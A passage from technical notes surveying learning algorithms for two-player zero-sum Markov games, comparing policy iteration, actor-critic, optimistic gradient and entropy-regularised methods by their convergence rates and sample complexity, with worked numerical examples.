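The value is 1. The maximiser demands and the minimiser ends the game at once, because continuing would mean losing 0.5 every round, or 2 in total. The naive procedure instead alternates between 0 and 2 forever. At v = 0, the minimiser loses only 0.5 by continuing, so it continues while the maximiser demands, and that pair has a payoff of 2. At v = 2, waiting is worth 1.5 in the matrix game and demanding only 1, so the maximiser waits. But a maximiser who always waits earns 0, which returns the procedure to v = 0.

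With one live state, the procedure is Newton's method for solving Tv = v, where T is Shapley's operator. Each step replaces T with its tangent at the current v, which amounts to assuming that neither player would change strategy if v changed. In this game T rises with slope 3/4 until v = 2/3, stays flat at 1 until v = 4/3, and then rises again. The solution is v = 1, but the tangent at v = 0 leads to 2 and the tangent at v = 2 leads back to 0, so the procedure cycles. With a single maximiser, T is the maximum of several straight lines, so its tangent never lies above it and cannot lead to a value above the true one.

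One remedy is to apply Shapley's operator several times before choosing the strategies. In this example, two applications turn 0 into 0.875 and 2 into 1.125. Both results lie on the flat stretch, where the matrix game has the right solution. With enough applications, the naive procedure converges geometrically in every discounted zero-sum Markov game.

### The repaired version

Hoffman and Karp's procedure, in which only one player's strategy survives from the matrix games, avoids the cycling. If the maximiser is that player, round k + 1 consists of two steps:

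1. Greedy step: in every state, x_{k+1} is the maximiser's optimal strategy in the matrix game built from v_k.
2. Evaluation step: v_{k+1}(s) = min over y of V(s; x_{k+1}, y).

In the game of demands, this method finds the value in one round. From v = 0 the maximiser demands, the minimiser's best response is to pay 1 and end the game, and v becomes 1. On the example game, the successive values are 0.667, 0.750, 0.762 and 0.7636. They approach 0.7639 from below because each is the worst-case payoff of the maximiser's current policy. Each round raises the value at least as much as one application of Shapley's operator would, so it multiplies the error by at most γ.

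Cevher (2022), in the previous year's edition of the same lectures, describes the computation in the two steps. The greedy step solves one linear program per state. The evaluation step solves a Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the maximiser's actions. Both steps need a full description of the game. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) uses the same scheme but stores Q-values for action pairs instead of state values. The greedy step then needs no transition probabilities, but the table has A × B entries for every state.

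### How errors build up over the rounds

A learner that estimates from samples carries out both steps imperfectly. Let V_k be the true worst-case payoff of x_k, and suppose that v_k is within ε_e of V_k in every state. Suppose also that the strategy x_{k+1} guarantees, in the matrix games built from v_k, at most ε_g less than their value. Write T_x v for what a policy x guarantees in the matrix games built from v. Then

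T_{x_{k+1}} V_k ≥ T V_k − δ ≥ V_k − δ, where δ = ε_g + 2γε_e.

The evaluation error counts twice because replacing v_k with V_k changes both sides of the comparison, and each change is at most γε_e. The last inequality holds because the equilibrium strategies of the matrix games do at least as well as x_k.

So one round of x_{k+1} followed by payoffs V_k loses at most δ compared with V_k. Using x_{k+1} for ever loses at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). Putting this back into the first inequality gives

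V* − V_{k+1} ≤ γ · max over states of (V* − V_k) + δ/(1 − γ),

and after K rounds the maximiser's exploitability is at most

γᴷ/(1 − γ) + (ε_g + 2γε_e)/(1 − γ)².

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues derived the second term in 2015 for approximate versions of value iteration, policy iteration and intermediate schemes in which the second player improves its response for only a few steps. Their analysis also covers errors that are small only on average over states, but the bound then includes a concentrability coefficient.

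The first term shrinks geometrically, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The second term does not grow with K, so the effect of old errors fades, but more rounds cannot remove the term. It multiplies every error by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. If every evaluation in the example game is 0.05 too high, the procedure settles at v = 0.8 and plays H with probability 0.375, which guarantees 0.750. The exploitability stays at 0.014 however long the players continue. The bound is 0.2, which is loose here, but it holds for every game.

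### Replacing both steps with learning

Alacaoglu, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Framework for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replace the linear programs and the exact best response with two learning methods that work from observed play. Both agents see the state, the joint reward and the next state, but not each other's actions or policy. Before play begins, the agents agree on the order of the stages, which Alacaoglu et al. call an "etiquette".

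In the greedy stage, both players learn while v stays fixed. Each r + γv(s′) is an unbiased sample of one entry of the matrix game, and a player can estimate the payoffs of its own actions without seeing which entry was sampled. A standard estimate divides the sample by the probability of the action the player picked and assigns zero to its other actions. On average, this equals the payoff of each action against the opponent's current strategy. In the example game with v = 0.667, suppose the maximiser picks H with probability 0.4, receives 1 and play continues. The estimate is (1 + 0.333)/0.4 = 3.33 for H and 0 for T. If the minimiser also picks H with probability 0.4, the true payoffs are both 0.733, so a single estimate is very noisy.

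The players feed these estimates to a stochastic forward-reflected-backward method. If g_t is the gradient at step t, the basic form is

x_{t+1} = Proj[ x_t + η(2g_t − g_{t−1}) ],

with a minus sign for the minimiser. The forward part is the move along the gradient, the reflected part is the correction g_t − g_{t−1}, and the backward part is the projection onto valid probabilities. The correction is the same one that optimistic updates use to predict the opponent's next move, so the method avoids the outward drift of plain gradient steps.

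How long this stage takes depends on the noise in the payoffs. With exact payoffs, a theorem that Cevher states for the closely related extragradient method bounds the duality gap of the average strategies by 4L/T after T steps, where L is the largest singular value of the payoff table. For the example's matrix game at the equilibrium value, L is 1.618, so about 647 steps guarantee a gap of 0.01. With sampled payoffs, the gap falls only as one over the square root of the number of samples, so reaching a gap of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² samples.

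In the evaluation stage, the maximiser keeps its new policy fixed and the minimiser looks for a best response by policy mirror descent. In every state it picks the probabilities that minimise

η · Σ y(b)·q_y(s,b) + KL(y‖y_old),

the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 gives y(b) ∝ y_old(b)·exp(−η·q_y(s,b)), which is the natural policy gradient step. A temporal-difference critic supplies the Q-values. Since the maximiser does not move, the minimiser's environment really is fixed. The one-learner proof applies in full, including the step that fails when both players learn together.

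In the first round of the example game, v = 0, so the matrix game's payoff is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and the maximiser picks H half the time. The minimiser's best response is to always play T, which holds the payoff to 0.667. If the minimiser starts at one half and takes exact natural steps with η/(1 − γ) = 1, it comes within 0.01 of this payoff after 18 steps. The next greedy stage receives the resulting estimate of 0.675 and returns a probability of 0.398 for H, which guarantees 0.751. With the exact 0.667, the probability would have been 0.400 and the guarantee 0.750.

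Later evaluations are easier because the minimiser's choices affect the payoff less as the maximiser nears equilibrium. Against a maximiser at 0.398, every minimiser policy yields between 0.751 and 0.797, so even an untrained minimiser at one half gives an estimate within 0.02 of the correct value.

### Bias between the stages

If each stage can reach an error of δ with about 1/δ² samples, and the number of rounds is logarithmic, the total is of order 1/ε². This bound is harder to reach than it looks because the evaluation stage is itself a loop, in which the minimiser takes many steps and each step needs a critic. If every critic run had to be accurate to within δ by itself, each step would take about 1/δ² transitions, and the total would be multiplied by the number of steps.

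Noise in one critic run tends to cancel against noise in the next, so a minimiser that takes many small steps averages it out. Bias does not cancel, but in a temporal-difference critic it shrinks geometrically with the length of the run. The critic in the example removes 6.25 per cent of its error in an average update, so less than 0.2 per cent remains after 100 transitions. Short critic runs can therefore keep the bias small while the actor averages out the noise.

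The evaluation stage still introduces some bias into the greedy stage. If the minimiser stops before reaching its best response, the estimate is higher than the maximiser's true worst case, for example 0.675 instead of 0.667. The next matrix games are then slightly wrong, and taking more samples in the greedy stage cannot correct them. Alacaoglu and colleagues use a careful analysis of this bias to obtain an overall sample complexity of order 1/ε², the same order as for a single-agent natural actor-critic.

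### The two sample bounds and their assumption

The 1/ε² bound assumes that every action's probability stays above a fixed positive number during learning. Single-agent analyses make the same assumption, because an action a player almost never picks yields almost no data about its payoff.

The assumption fits poorly with the evaluation stage, where the best response is usually deterministic. In the first round of the example, a minimiser that plays H at least 10 per cent of the time cannot bring the payoff below 0.690, which is 0.023 above the worst case. To come within 0.01, it has to play H less than 4.5 per cent of the time, and this limit falls as ε shrinks. No positive lower bound on the probabilities can hold for all ε in this game, so it seems best to read 1/ε² as describing runs that stop while the probabilities are still well above zero.

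Without the assumption, the players can force exploration by occasionally picking a random action instead of following their policies. Random actions also make the policy worse, so their share has to shrink as the target accuracy improves. The bound then becomes 1/ε⁴.

Alacaoglu and colleagues state that the 1/ε⁴ result also improves on the best earlier one in its dependence on γ, the number of states, and the number of actions for each player. In this kind of proof, the error inequality requires each stage to reach an error δ of order (1 − γ)²ε, so a stage that needs 1/δ² samples contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, in addition to any dependence of its own on the horizon. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, with the error budget split evenly between the two terms, the players need 51 rounds and δ can be at most 0.0005. Then 1/δ² is 4 million, while 1/ε² is 100.

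Learners that can query a simulator, and so estimate the whole game before solving it, have better sample bounds. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) proves a bound of order 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) that holds for any planning method used to solve the estimated game. If the planner meets a stability condition, the bound nearly matches the lower bound, which scales as 1/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.9, 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is 100,000 and 1/(1 − γ)³ is 1,000. A natural actor-critic uses neither a simulator nor an estimated model, and its proven bound has higher powers of 1/(1 − γ) as a result.

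### Experiments

Alacaoglu and colleagues tested their algorithms on two small problems: a two-player bandit, which is a matrix game whose payoffs the players learn by playing it, and Alesia, a bidding game that Perolat and colleagues had also used. In Alesia, both players start with a budget and bid part of it simultaneously in each round. Both lose what they bid, and a token moves one place in favour of the higher bidder, who wins by pushing it off the board. The state consists of the two remaining budgets and the token's position. Good policies have to randomise, because an opponent can beat a predictable bidder by bidding one more or saving its money.

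In these tests the two-stage method outperformed optimistic gradient descent-ascent for Markov games, which Wei, Lee and colleagues published in 2021. In Cevher's description of this earlier method, each stage has every player play a batch of rounds, average the observed r + γv(s′) for each action over the visits in which it took that action, and then take one optimistic gradient step in every state. Cevher says this method takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ stages.

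The comparison supports the theory only in part. The bandit experiment tests the greedy stage but not how values pass between the stages, because a bandit has no future play. Alesia tests this, but with policies that fit in a table. Neither experiment measures how the sample count grows as ε shrinks, which is what the theorems bound.

### A nested extragradient method

Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Sample Efficient Stochastic Policy Extragradient Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Game*, keep the two loops but drop the one-player problem, so neither player is held fixed while the other computes a full best response. Both players receive an entropy bonus and solve the regularised matrix games by extragradient steps, using several stochastic estimators for the values those steps need. The outer loop then updates the values, and the players repeat the process. This resembles Shapley's value iteration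 more than policy iteration.

The sample complexity is of order

A_max / (μ_min · ε^5.5 · (1 − γ)^13.5),

up to logarithms, where A_max is the larger number of actions and μ_min is a lower bound on how often play visits any state in the long run. The guarantee covers the duality gap, so it applies to both policies at once. The horizon factor alone is about 12,000 at γ = 0.5 and 3 × 10¹³ at γ = 0.9. This is a large improvement on the 1/ε^12.5 of independent policy gradient, but it is well short of the two-stage method, even in that method's version with forced exploration.

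For Wei and colleagues, the table below gives Cevher's count, in which a stage contains many transitions. The figures include only the dependence on ε.

| Method | Published | Order | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues, policy gradient | 2021 | 1/ε^12.5 episodes | Agreement on who learns slowly |
| Chen, Ma and Zhou, nested extragradient | 2022 | 1/ε^5.5 samples | Play that keeps reaching every state |
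| Wei and colleagues, optimistic gradient with a critic | 2021 | 1/ε⁴ stages | Both players update by the same rule |
| Alacaoglu and colleagues, with exploration | 2022 | 1/ε⁴ samples | Agreed stages |
| Alacaoglu and colleagues, without exploration | 2022 | 1/ε² samples | Agreed stages and probabilities bounded away from zero |
| Model-based planning | 2020 | 1/ε² samples | A simulator |

### Getting a policy for the other player

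Policy iteration gives a guarantee only for the player whose strategy it keeps from the greedy step. The minimiser's policy at the end of an evaluation stage is a best response to one opponent, and it can be very easy to exploit. In the example, the best response to a maximiser at 0.4 is to always play T, and a maximiser who then switched to T would earn 1 instead of 0.764.

A better candidate for the minimiser is its strategy from the last greedy stage, which solves the matrix games for both players. If the value estimate v is within e of V* in every state, the resulting policy has an exploitability of at most (ε_g + 2γe)/(1 − γ). The run already computes this strategy, but at γ = 0.99 the bound can be 198 times the error in v. Since the number of samples scales as 1/ε², offsetting that factor with a more accurate v would take about 39,000 times as many.

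The role swap that Daskalakis and colleagues suggest for their method also works here. The algorithm runs a second time with the players' roles exchanged, and each player keeps the policy from the run in which it was the greedy player. This only doubles the number of samples, so the sample complexity has the same order in ε for a full equilibrium as for one player's policy.

### What the etiquette requires

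The players must agree in advance on which of them holds its policy fixed and how long each stage lasts, but after that they need not exchange messages. The critic's error r + γv(s′) − v(s) contains no actions, so the maximiser can run the critic updates during the evaluation stage while holding its policy fixed. Both players see the same rewards and states, so if they start from the same estimate and use the same step sizes, they end the stage with identical values.

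In self-play such an agreement has no downside, but two opponents in a real contest have reasons to break it. In the first round of the example, suppose the minimiser always picks H during the evaluation stage instead of learning its best response. The payoff is then 1 instead of 0.667, so the maximiser builds its next matrix game from v = 1 and switches to playing H with probability one third. That policy guarantees only 0.667, no more than the one it replaced. Holding a policy fixed also gives a real opponent time to exploit it, although the maximiser's loss per game is at most that policy's exploitability.

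Methods exist for learners without such an agreement. For example, *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* studies players who adjust only to their own payoffs.

The nested loops are a drawback even in self-play. The designer has to set the length of every stage before the run, based on a target accuracy and constants that are hard to know. A stage that ends too early leaves a bias that later samples cannot remove. Stages that are too long waste data, since the players use most of their samples to refine solutions to matrix games that the next round will replace. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) and Cen and colleagues update the policies and the values together at every step instead of in stages.

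## Simultaneous updates with a slowly changing critic

In a single-loop method, both players update their policies in every state at every step, using the same rule, while the critic moves its value estimates slightly towards the current payoffs. The theorems below assume exact values, so their guarantees are in terms of the number of updates, not the number of observed transitions.

### One matrix game per state

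*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* sets out the design that these methods share. The critic holds an estimate v_t(s) for every state and turns it into a payoff table, Q_t(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a,b)·v_t(s′). In each state, the players run a learning rule for matrix games on that state's table. The critic then updates

v_{t+1}(s) = (1 − α)·v_t(s) + α·x_tᵀQ_t y_t,

where the last term is the payoff of the current policies in the table for state s.

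If the players always played the equilibrium strategies of the current tables, this would be a damped version of Shapley's scheme. Each update would multiply the error in v by at most 1 − α(1 − γ) instead of γ. In the example game, the factor near the solution is 0.309 for α = 1 and 0.993 for α = 0.01, so the error takes about 100 updates to halve with the slow critic.

In return, a small α keeps the tables nearly fixed from one step to the next. Starting from v = 0 with both players at one half, an update with α = 1 raises v to 0.5 and lowers the equilibrium probability of H from 0.5 to 0.429. With α = 0.01, v rises to 0.005 and the equilibrium probability falls to 0.4994. Learners that take small steps can follow the change at α = 0.01 but not the one at α = 1.

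An eager critic, at the other extreme, uses α = 1. In an episodic game, where the critic works backwards from the last round, an eager critic evaluates the current policies exactly. Combining it with multiplicative weights gives two independent natural policy gradient learners. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* tested them on a game with two rounds, four states and two actions per player, in which rewards were about ten times as large in the second round as in the first. With a step size of 1, the learners did not converge. With a step size of T^(−1/2), the gap of their averaged policies fell only as about T^(−0.31) over runs of up to ten million updates. When a slow critic was used with the same multiplicative weights, the gap fell as T^(−0.57).

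Both versions converged at similar rates in the second round, but in the first round the eager learners oscillated around a policy with a nonzero gap. A simple example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose a match on T always gives a reward of 1, while the reward for a match on H alternates between 2 and 0 because the policies in the next state keep swinging. Both matches give 1 on average, so in the average table each player should pick H half the time. Suppose also that the minimiser picks T whenever a match on H gives 2, and H whenever it gives 0. Its average policy is one half, yet the maximiser gets nothing from H in any update and 1 from T in every second update, so it drifts towards T. Averaging removes oscillation when the table is fixed, but fails when the table oscillates in step with the opponent.

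### Five properties and a decaying critic rate

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for discounted games. They wanted a rule with five properties:

- Rational: against an opponent with a fixed policy, the player converges to a best response.
- Convergent: if both players use the rule, they reach an equilibrium.
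- Agnostic: neither player needs to know the opponent's actions.
- Symmetric: both players use the same rule with the same step size.
- Last-iterate: the final policies converge, at a rate that holds after finitely many updates.

Bowling and Veloso proposed the first two properties, rationality and convergence, in 2001. Many earlier algorithms were convergent but not rational. Littman's minimax-Q, for example, learns the equilibrium policy even against a weak opponent, when a best response would win by more.

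In every state, the players run optimistic gradient steps. With a bar marking the predicted policy, which the player actually uses, the maximiser computes

x_{t+1} = Proj[ x_t + η·Q_t ȳ_t ],
x̄_{t+1} = Proj[ x_{t+1} + η·Q_t ȳ_t ],

and the minimiser does the same with a minus sign. The critic's rate decays as α_t = (K + 1)/(K + t), where K = 2/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this is 1 at the first update, 0.175 at the hundredth and 0.021 at the thousandth. The estimate is then a weighted average of all past payoffs, with about half the weight on the latest 3 per cent of updates.

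Convergence implies rationality. If the opponent's policy is fixed, averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over that policy gives a new game in which the opponent has only one action. The learner never sees the opponent's actions, so it behaves identically in both games. The opponent in the new game also follows the learning rule, because it has only one policy available. The convergence theorem therefore applies to the new game, and the learner's equilibrium policy there is its best response in the original game.

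Wei and colleagues prove that the duality gap, averaged over all the policy pairs of the run, falls as √(log T/T), so reaching an average gap of ε takes on the order of S³/((1 − γ)⁹ε²) updates. They also prove that the squared distance of the last policies from the set of equilibria falls as 1/T, but with a factor of 1/C⁴. Here C is the largest number such that, in every state, any strategy pair's gap in the matrix game built from V* is at least C times its distance from equilibrium.

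This constant varies greatly between games. In the example game, C is 0.437, so 1/C⁴ is about 27. In a game where the maximiser's two actions have payoffs of 0.50 and 0.49 whatever the opponent does, C is 0.007 and 1/C⁴ is 400 million. In that second game, a policy can be far from equilibrium while losing almost nothing, so the distance shrinks slowly. Cevher's count of 1/ε⁴ stages for this method, quoted in the previous section, does not match the paper's count. In the paper, the fourth power applies to the number of transitions that sampled play needs to bring the mean squared distance below a given level.

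The proof starts from the analysis of a fixed matrix game. Each optimistic step there reduces the squared distance from equilibrium by an amount that depends on how much the policies move within the step, but adds a penalty of η² times their movement since the previous step. For small η the reductions outweigh the penalties, so the distance shrinks geometrically. A changing table Q_t adds two more penalties, one for its change since the last step and one for its distance from the true table Q*. Wei and colleagues bound both by weighted sums of past policy movements, so the reductions can cancel most of them too. The remainder is proportional to the critic's learning rate α_t and vanishes only because α_t tends to zero, so the geometric rate is lost.

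### A constant critic rate

Cen and colleagues (2022) recover a geometric rate by adding an entropy bonus and keeping the critic's rate constant. The learner in each state is the regularised optimistic update for matrix games. At step t, the maximiser first predicts its next policy from the current table:

x̄_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ x_t(a|s)^(1−ητ) · exp(η·(Q_t ȳ_t)(s,a)).

The minimiser does the same with the sign of η reversed inside the exponential. The critic then updates its table and its values:

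Q_{t+1}(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a,b)·v_t(s′),
v_{t+1}(s) = (1 − α)·v_t(s) + α·[ x̄_{t+1}ᵀQ_{t+1}ȳ_{t+1} + τH(x̄_{t+1}) − τH(ȳ_{t+1}) ].

Finally, the players repeat the policy step from the same starting point with the new table:

x_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ x_t(a|s)^(1−ητ) · exp(η·(Q_{t+1}ȳ_{t+1})(s,a)).

The critic's rate is α = ητ. The logarithm of the policy is a weighted sum of past payoffs whose weights are multiplied by 1 − ητ at each step, and the critic discounts its past estimates at the same rate. Both therefore depend mainly on about the last 1/(ητ) updates. The influence of an early error falls geometrically, whereas under the decaying schedule of Wei and colleagues it falls only as a power of t.

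If η is at most (1 − γ)³/(32000·S), the theorem bounds the KL divergence from the quantal response equilibrium to the policies x_t and y_t, averaged over states, by

3000/((1 − γ)²τ) · (1 − (1 − γ)ητ/4)ᵗ.

The table's error and the regularised duality gap of the predicted policies shrink by the same factor per step, with different constants in front. With the largest allowed η, the number of updates is of order S·log(1/ε)/((1 − γ)⁴τ). Choosing τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2(log A + log B)) limits the entropy bias to ε/2, so reaching a duality gap of ε in the original game takes S/((1 − γ)⁵ε) updates.

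The proof couples three inequalities:

1. Policy. One step multiplies the KL divergence from equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ, adds an error of 2η times the distance between the critic's table and the correct one, and subtracts almost the entire KL divergence between successive predicted policies.
2. Critic. The table's current error is at most (1 + γ)/2 times a weighted average of its past errors, plus a small multiple of its recent changes.
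3. Movement. The table's latest change is at most (1 + γ)/2 times a weighted average of earlier changes, plus a term proportional to how far the policies have moved.

Since (1 + γ)/2 is below 1, unrolling the last two inequalities leaves only policy movement on the right. The total critic error then contributes at most 31250·η·S/(1 − γ)³ times that movement, and the policy inequality subtracts the movement with a coefficient just under 1. The subtracted term cancels the critic error if η is at most (1 − γ)³/(32000·S), which is the source of the constant in the theorem.

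The method is limited in practice because it requires exact values. Each player also needs the entropy of the opponent's policy to update the critic, so the players have to exchange one number per state at every step. Cen and colleagues leave open whether one can drop the entropy terms from the critic.

### Averaging within each state

In episodic games, the first fast results came from an update called optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader. It recomputes the policy at every step from a weighted sum of all past payoffs, and counts the latest payoff again as a prediction:

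x_t(a) ∝ exp( (η/w_t)·[ Σ w_i·(Q_i y_i)(a) + w_t·(Q_{t−1} y_{t−1})(a) ] ), summing over i < t.

With equal weights, this is optimistic multiplicative weights. Here the weights w_i grow with i because later tables come from a better critic. The critic uses the decaying rate of Wei and colleagues, with K set to the horizon H. The output is the weighted average of each player's past policies, computed separately in each state.

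In the earlier example of why averaging whole policies fails, the maximiser kept to its equilibrium policy and had no regret over whole episodes, although the minimiser's average policy was wrong. Here, regret is measured separately in each state, using that state's own table. With v fixed at 0.764, the maximiser received 0.764 but would have earned 0.829 against the minimiser's average by always picking T. Its regret in that state is 0.065, so a learner would not have stayed at the equilibrium policy.

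*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* proved that the gap of these averages falls as T^(−5/6), or as 1/T if each player keeps its own value estimate. Yang and Ma (2022), in *O(T⁻¹) Convergence of Optimistic-Follow-the-Regularized-Leader in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved the 1/T rate for the unmodified method. This was difficult because the critic's error depends on the larger of the two players' regrets, while optimism most easily bounds their sum.

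In a fixed matrix game, the sum of the two players' regrets is never negative, so an upper bound on it also limits how much the policies move, and therefore each player's regret. When the payoff tables change, the sum can be negative. Yang and Ma show that it is at least minus a multiple of the critic's error, which is enough to solve for that error round by round, from the last round backward. With a step size of 1/(8H²), the gap is at most 2560·H⁵·log(AB)/T.

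### The rates side by side

The table lists known results with exact values, up to logarithmic factors. Cen and colleagues worked out the discounted entries for the other methods up to 2022, using 1/ρ_min as a crude bound wherever a proof involves a measure of state coverage. The constants c and C depend on the game.

| Method | Published | Game | Loops | Same rule for both players | Policies with a guarantee | Updates to a gap of ε |
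|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration (Zhao; Alacaoglu) | 2022 | Discounted | Nested | No | Last, one player | 1/(ρ_min(1−γ)³ε) |
| Value iteration with regularised matrix games | 2021 | Discounted | Nested | Yes | Last | 1/((1−γ)³ε) |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2022 | Discounted | Single | No | Last, one player | S²/(ρ_min⁵(1−γ)¹⁴c⁴ε³) |
| Wei and colleagues | 2021 | Discounted | Single | Yes | Gap averaged over the run | S³/((1−γ)⁹ε²) |
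| Wei and colleagues | 2021 | Discounted | Single | Yes | Last | S⁵√(A+B)/((1−γ)¹⁶C⁴ε²) |
| Cen and colleagues | 2022 | Discounted | Single | Yes | Last | S/((1−γ)⁵ε) |
| *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* | 2022 | Episodic | Single | Yes | Average in each state | H^5.6/ε^1.2 |
| The same, with two value estimates | 2022 | Episodic | Single | Yes | Average in each state | H⁴/ε |
| Yang and Ma | 2022 | Episodic | Single | Yes | Average in each state | H⁵/ε |
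| Cen and colleagues | 2022 | Episodic | Single | Yes | Last | H³/ε |

For discounted games, solving each regularised matrix game nearly to optimality before updating the values has a better bound than single-loop methods. It takes 1/((1 − γ)³ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, that is 10,000 times fewer than the bound of Cen and colleagues. The main advantage of a single loop is that it has no inner problems to tune, though the entropy-regularised version still needs a target accuracy in advance to set its temperature.

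### A geometric rate without regularisation

The regularised method converges geometrically, but to the equilibrium of the regularised game, not the original one. Shrinking τ to correct this brings back the factor of 1/ε. In *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?*, Song, Lee and Yang (2023) prove a geometric rate to an equilibrium of the original game by switching between two algorithms.

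One optimistic gradient method uses a slow critic that averages past value estimates. It converges from any starting point, but only at a rate of log T/T, because the average still includes errors from early updates. A second method uses the exact payoff of the current policies as its value estimate. Near an equilibrium, this estimate is more accurate than an average over the past, and the policies converge geometrically. Far from an equilibrium, it changes too quickly for the existing proofs to apply, so whether the second method converges from every starting point is an open problem.

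The players do not know how close to equilibrium they must be before switching to the fast method, so they alternate, running the slow method for 2ᵏ updates and the fast one for 4ᵏ in round k. The tenth round, for example, has 1,024 slow updates and about a million fast ones. Once k is large enough, every slow phase ends inside the region where the fast method works. A slow phase can still increase the policies' distance from equilibrium, but by at most a constant factor per update, and the much longer fast phase more than reverses the increase. Both players follow the same rule, neither needs to know the other's policy, and the guarantee applies to the last policies.

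The number of updates therefore grows only as log(1/ε), but after a waiting period that the theorem bounds by M·log²(1/(ηη′))/(η⁴η′²), where η and η′ are the step sizes of the fast and slow methods and M depends on the game. With 100 states, ten actions per player and γ = 0.9, the largest step sizes that Song and colleagues allow are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁴. The factor 1/(η⁴η′²) alone is then about 4 × 10³¹. The theorem shows that a geometric rate is possible, but its bound is too large to usefully predict the running time.

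### More than two players

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends the method of Cen and colleagues to N players on a graph. Each player's reward is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player interactions with its neighbours, and all players' rewards sum to zero. Only players connected to everyone else can influence the next state, and each does so independently of the others' choices.

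Under these conditions, the last policies of the episodic game are an ε-equilibrium after about N²H³·log A/ε updates, with a step size of at most 1/(16N²H). The power of H is the same as for two players. The result does not extend to stationary policies in discounted games, because computing an approximate stationary equilibrium for this class is PPAD-hard with three or more players, though it is easier with two.

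Ma's critic leaves out the entropy terms, as Cen and colleagues had suggested trying. The method is still not independent, because every player knows the model and announces its whole policy after each update.

### The step size in numbers

For γ = 0.9 and 100 states, Cen and colleagues' theorem for discounted games allows a step size of at most 0.001/3,200,000, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose each player has ten actions and the target is a gap of 1, where payoffs can reach 10. The temperature is then 0.011, and each update multiplies the bound by 1 − 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. With the theorem's constants, the target gap is guaranteed after about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ updates, which would take 18 years at a million updates per second. Shapley's scheme reaches the same accuracy in at most 56 iterations, which require solving 5,600 ten-by-ten matrix games and take a laptop seconds.

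Someone who knows the model would therefore not choose the single-loop method at this step size to solve a discounted game. The theorem shows that some step size computable in advance always works, and that the number of updates needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Larger steps may also work, because the limit comes from requiring two terms of the proof to cancel in the worst possible game. The factor S in the limit stands in for the concentrability coefficient, which can be much smaller than S if no sequence of policies concentrates visits in a few states.

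Much of the restriction on the step size comes from the setting, since the episodic theorem allows step sizes up to 1/(8H), whatever the number of states. The payoff table in the last round is fixed, so the players converge there first, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. With H = 10 and the same actions and target, the step size limit is 0.0125, and the bound falls to the target after about 1.3 million updates. In the same case, Yang and Ma's bound for averaged policies reaches the target after about 1.2 billion updates.

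A discounted game can be approximated by an episodic one. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 44 rounds changes payoffs by less than 0.1, and the episodic theorem then allows a step size of 0.0028, about nine million times the limit for the discounted game. However, this approach requires a separate policy for each of the 44 rounds.

The regularised equilibrium is a saddle point, so near it a small change in either policy leaves the regularised payoff in each state unchanged to first order. Policy errors therefore have little effect on the critic, whose own error is multiplied by at most 1 − α(1 − γ) at each update, and the players face an almost fixed matrix game.

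In the example game, with the end of play counted as a second state and a target gap of 0.1, τ is 0.018 and the discounted theorem limits η to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The matrix-game theorem allows an η of 0.18, about 93,000 times as large. With η at 0.18, the KL divergence near the equilibrium halves at least once every 212 updates or so, whereas the discounted theorem guarantees a halving only every 157 million updates. This calculation does not cover updates that start far from the equilibrium, where the policies and the critic can still disturb each other.

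Experiments also support larger steps, though only on small games. In the two-round simulation, optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader converged at a rate of about 1/T with a step size of 1, although Yang and Ma's theorem allows at most 1/32. Ma ran ten random three-player games with five rounds and two states at the largest step the theorem permits, 1/720. The gap levelled off within 200,000 updates at τ = 0.1 and within 20 million at τ = 0.001, and the method was as accurate as a nested method given the same total number of updates. The step size that theory permits can therefore be usable in the episodic setting, but not in the discounted one.

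A designer with an exact model can compute the exact duality gap of any pair of policies by solving two single-agent problems, and so does not have to rely on either limit. The designer can raise the step size until the gap stops falling and keep the best pair found. Players who must estimate their payoffs from play cannot run this check, because neither knows the game.

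## Learning from one's own payoffs against an unseen opponent

Two players who do not know the game can learn it by playing, but each has much less information than players in the methods above. In the hardest version, a player sees only the state, its own action and its own payoff. Both players learn from one long run of play and cannot reset the game to a chosen state. Since 2021, researchers have gone from proving that such players eventually converge to proving a convergence rate whose exponent no method can improve.

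### Uncoupled, payoff-based and rational learning

Learning is uncoupled if each player's updates use only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. It is also payoff-based, or has bandit feedback, if each player sees payoffs only for the actions it picks. The optimistic updates for matrix games were uncoupled but not payoff-based, because each player saw the expected payoff of each of its actions.

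Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) also rule out messages and shared random numbers in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) assume even less in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, because their players need not know that the game is zero-sum or that they have an opponent.

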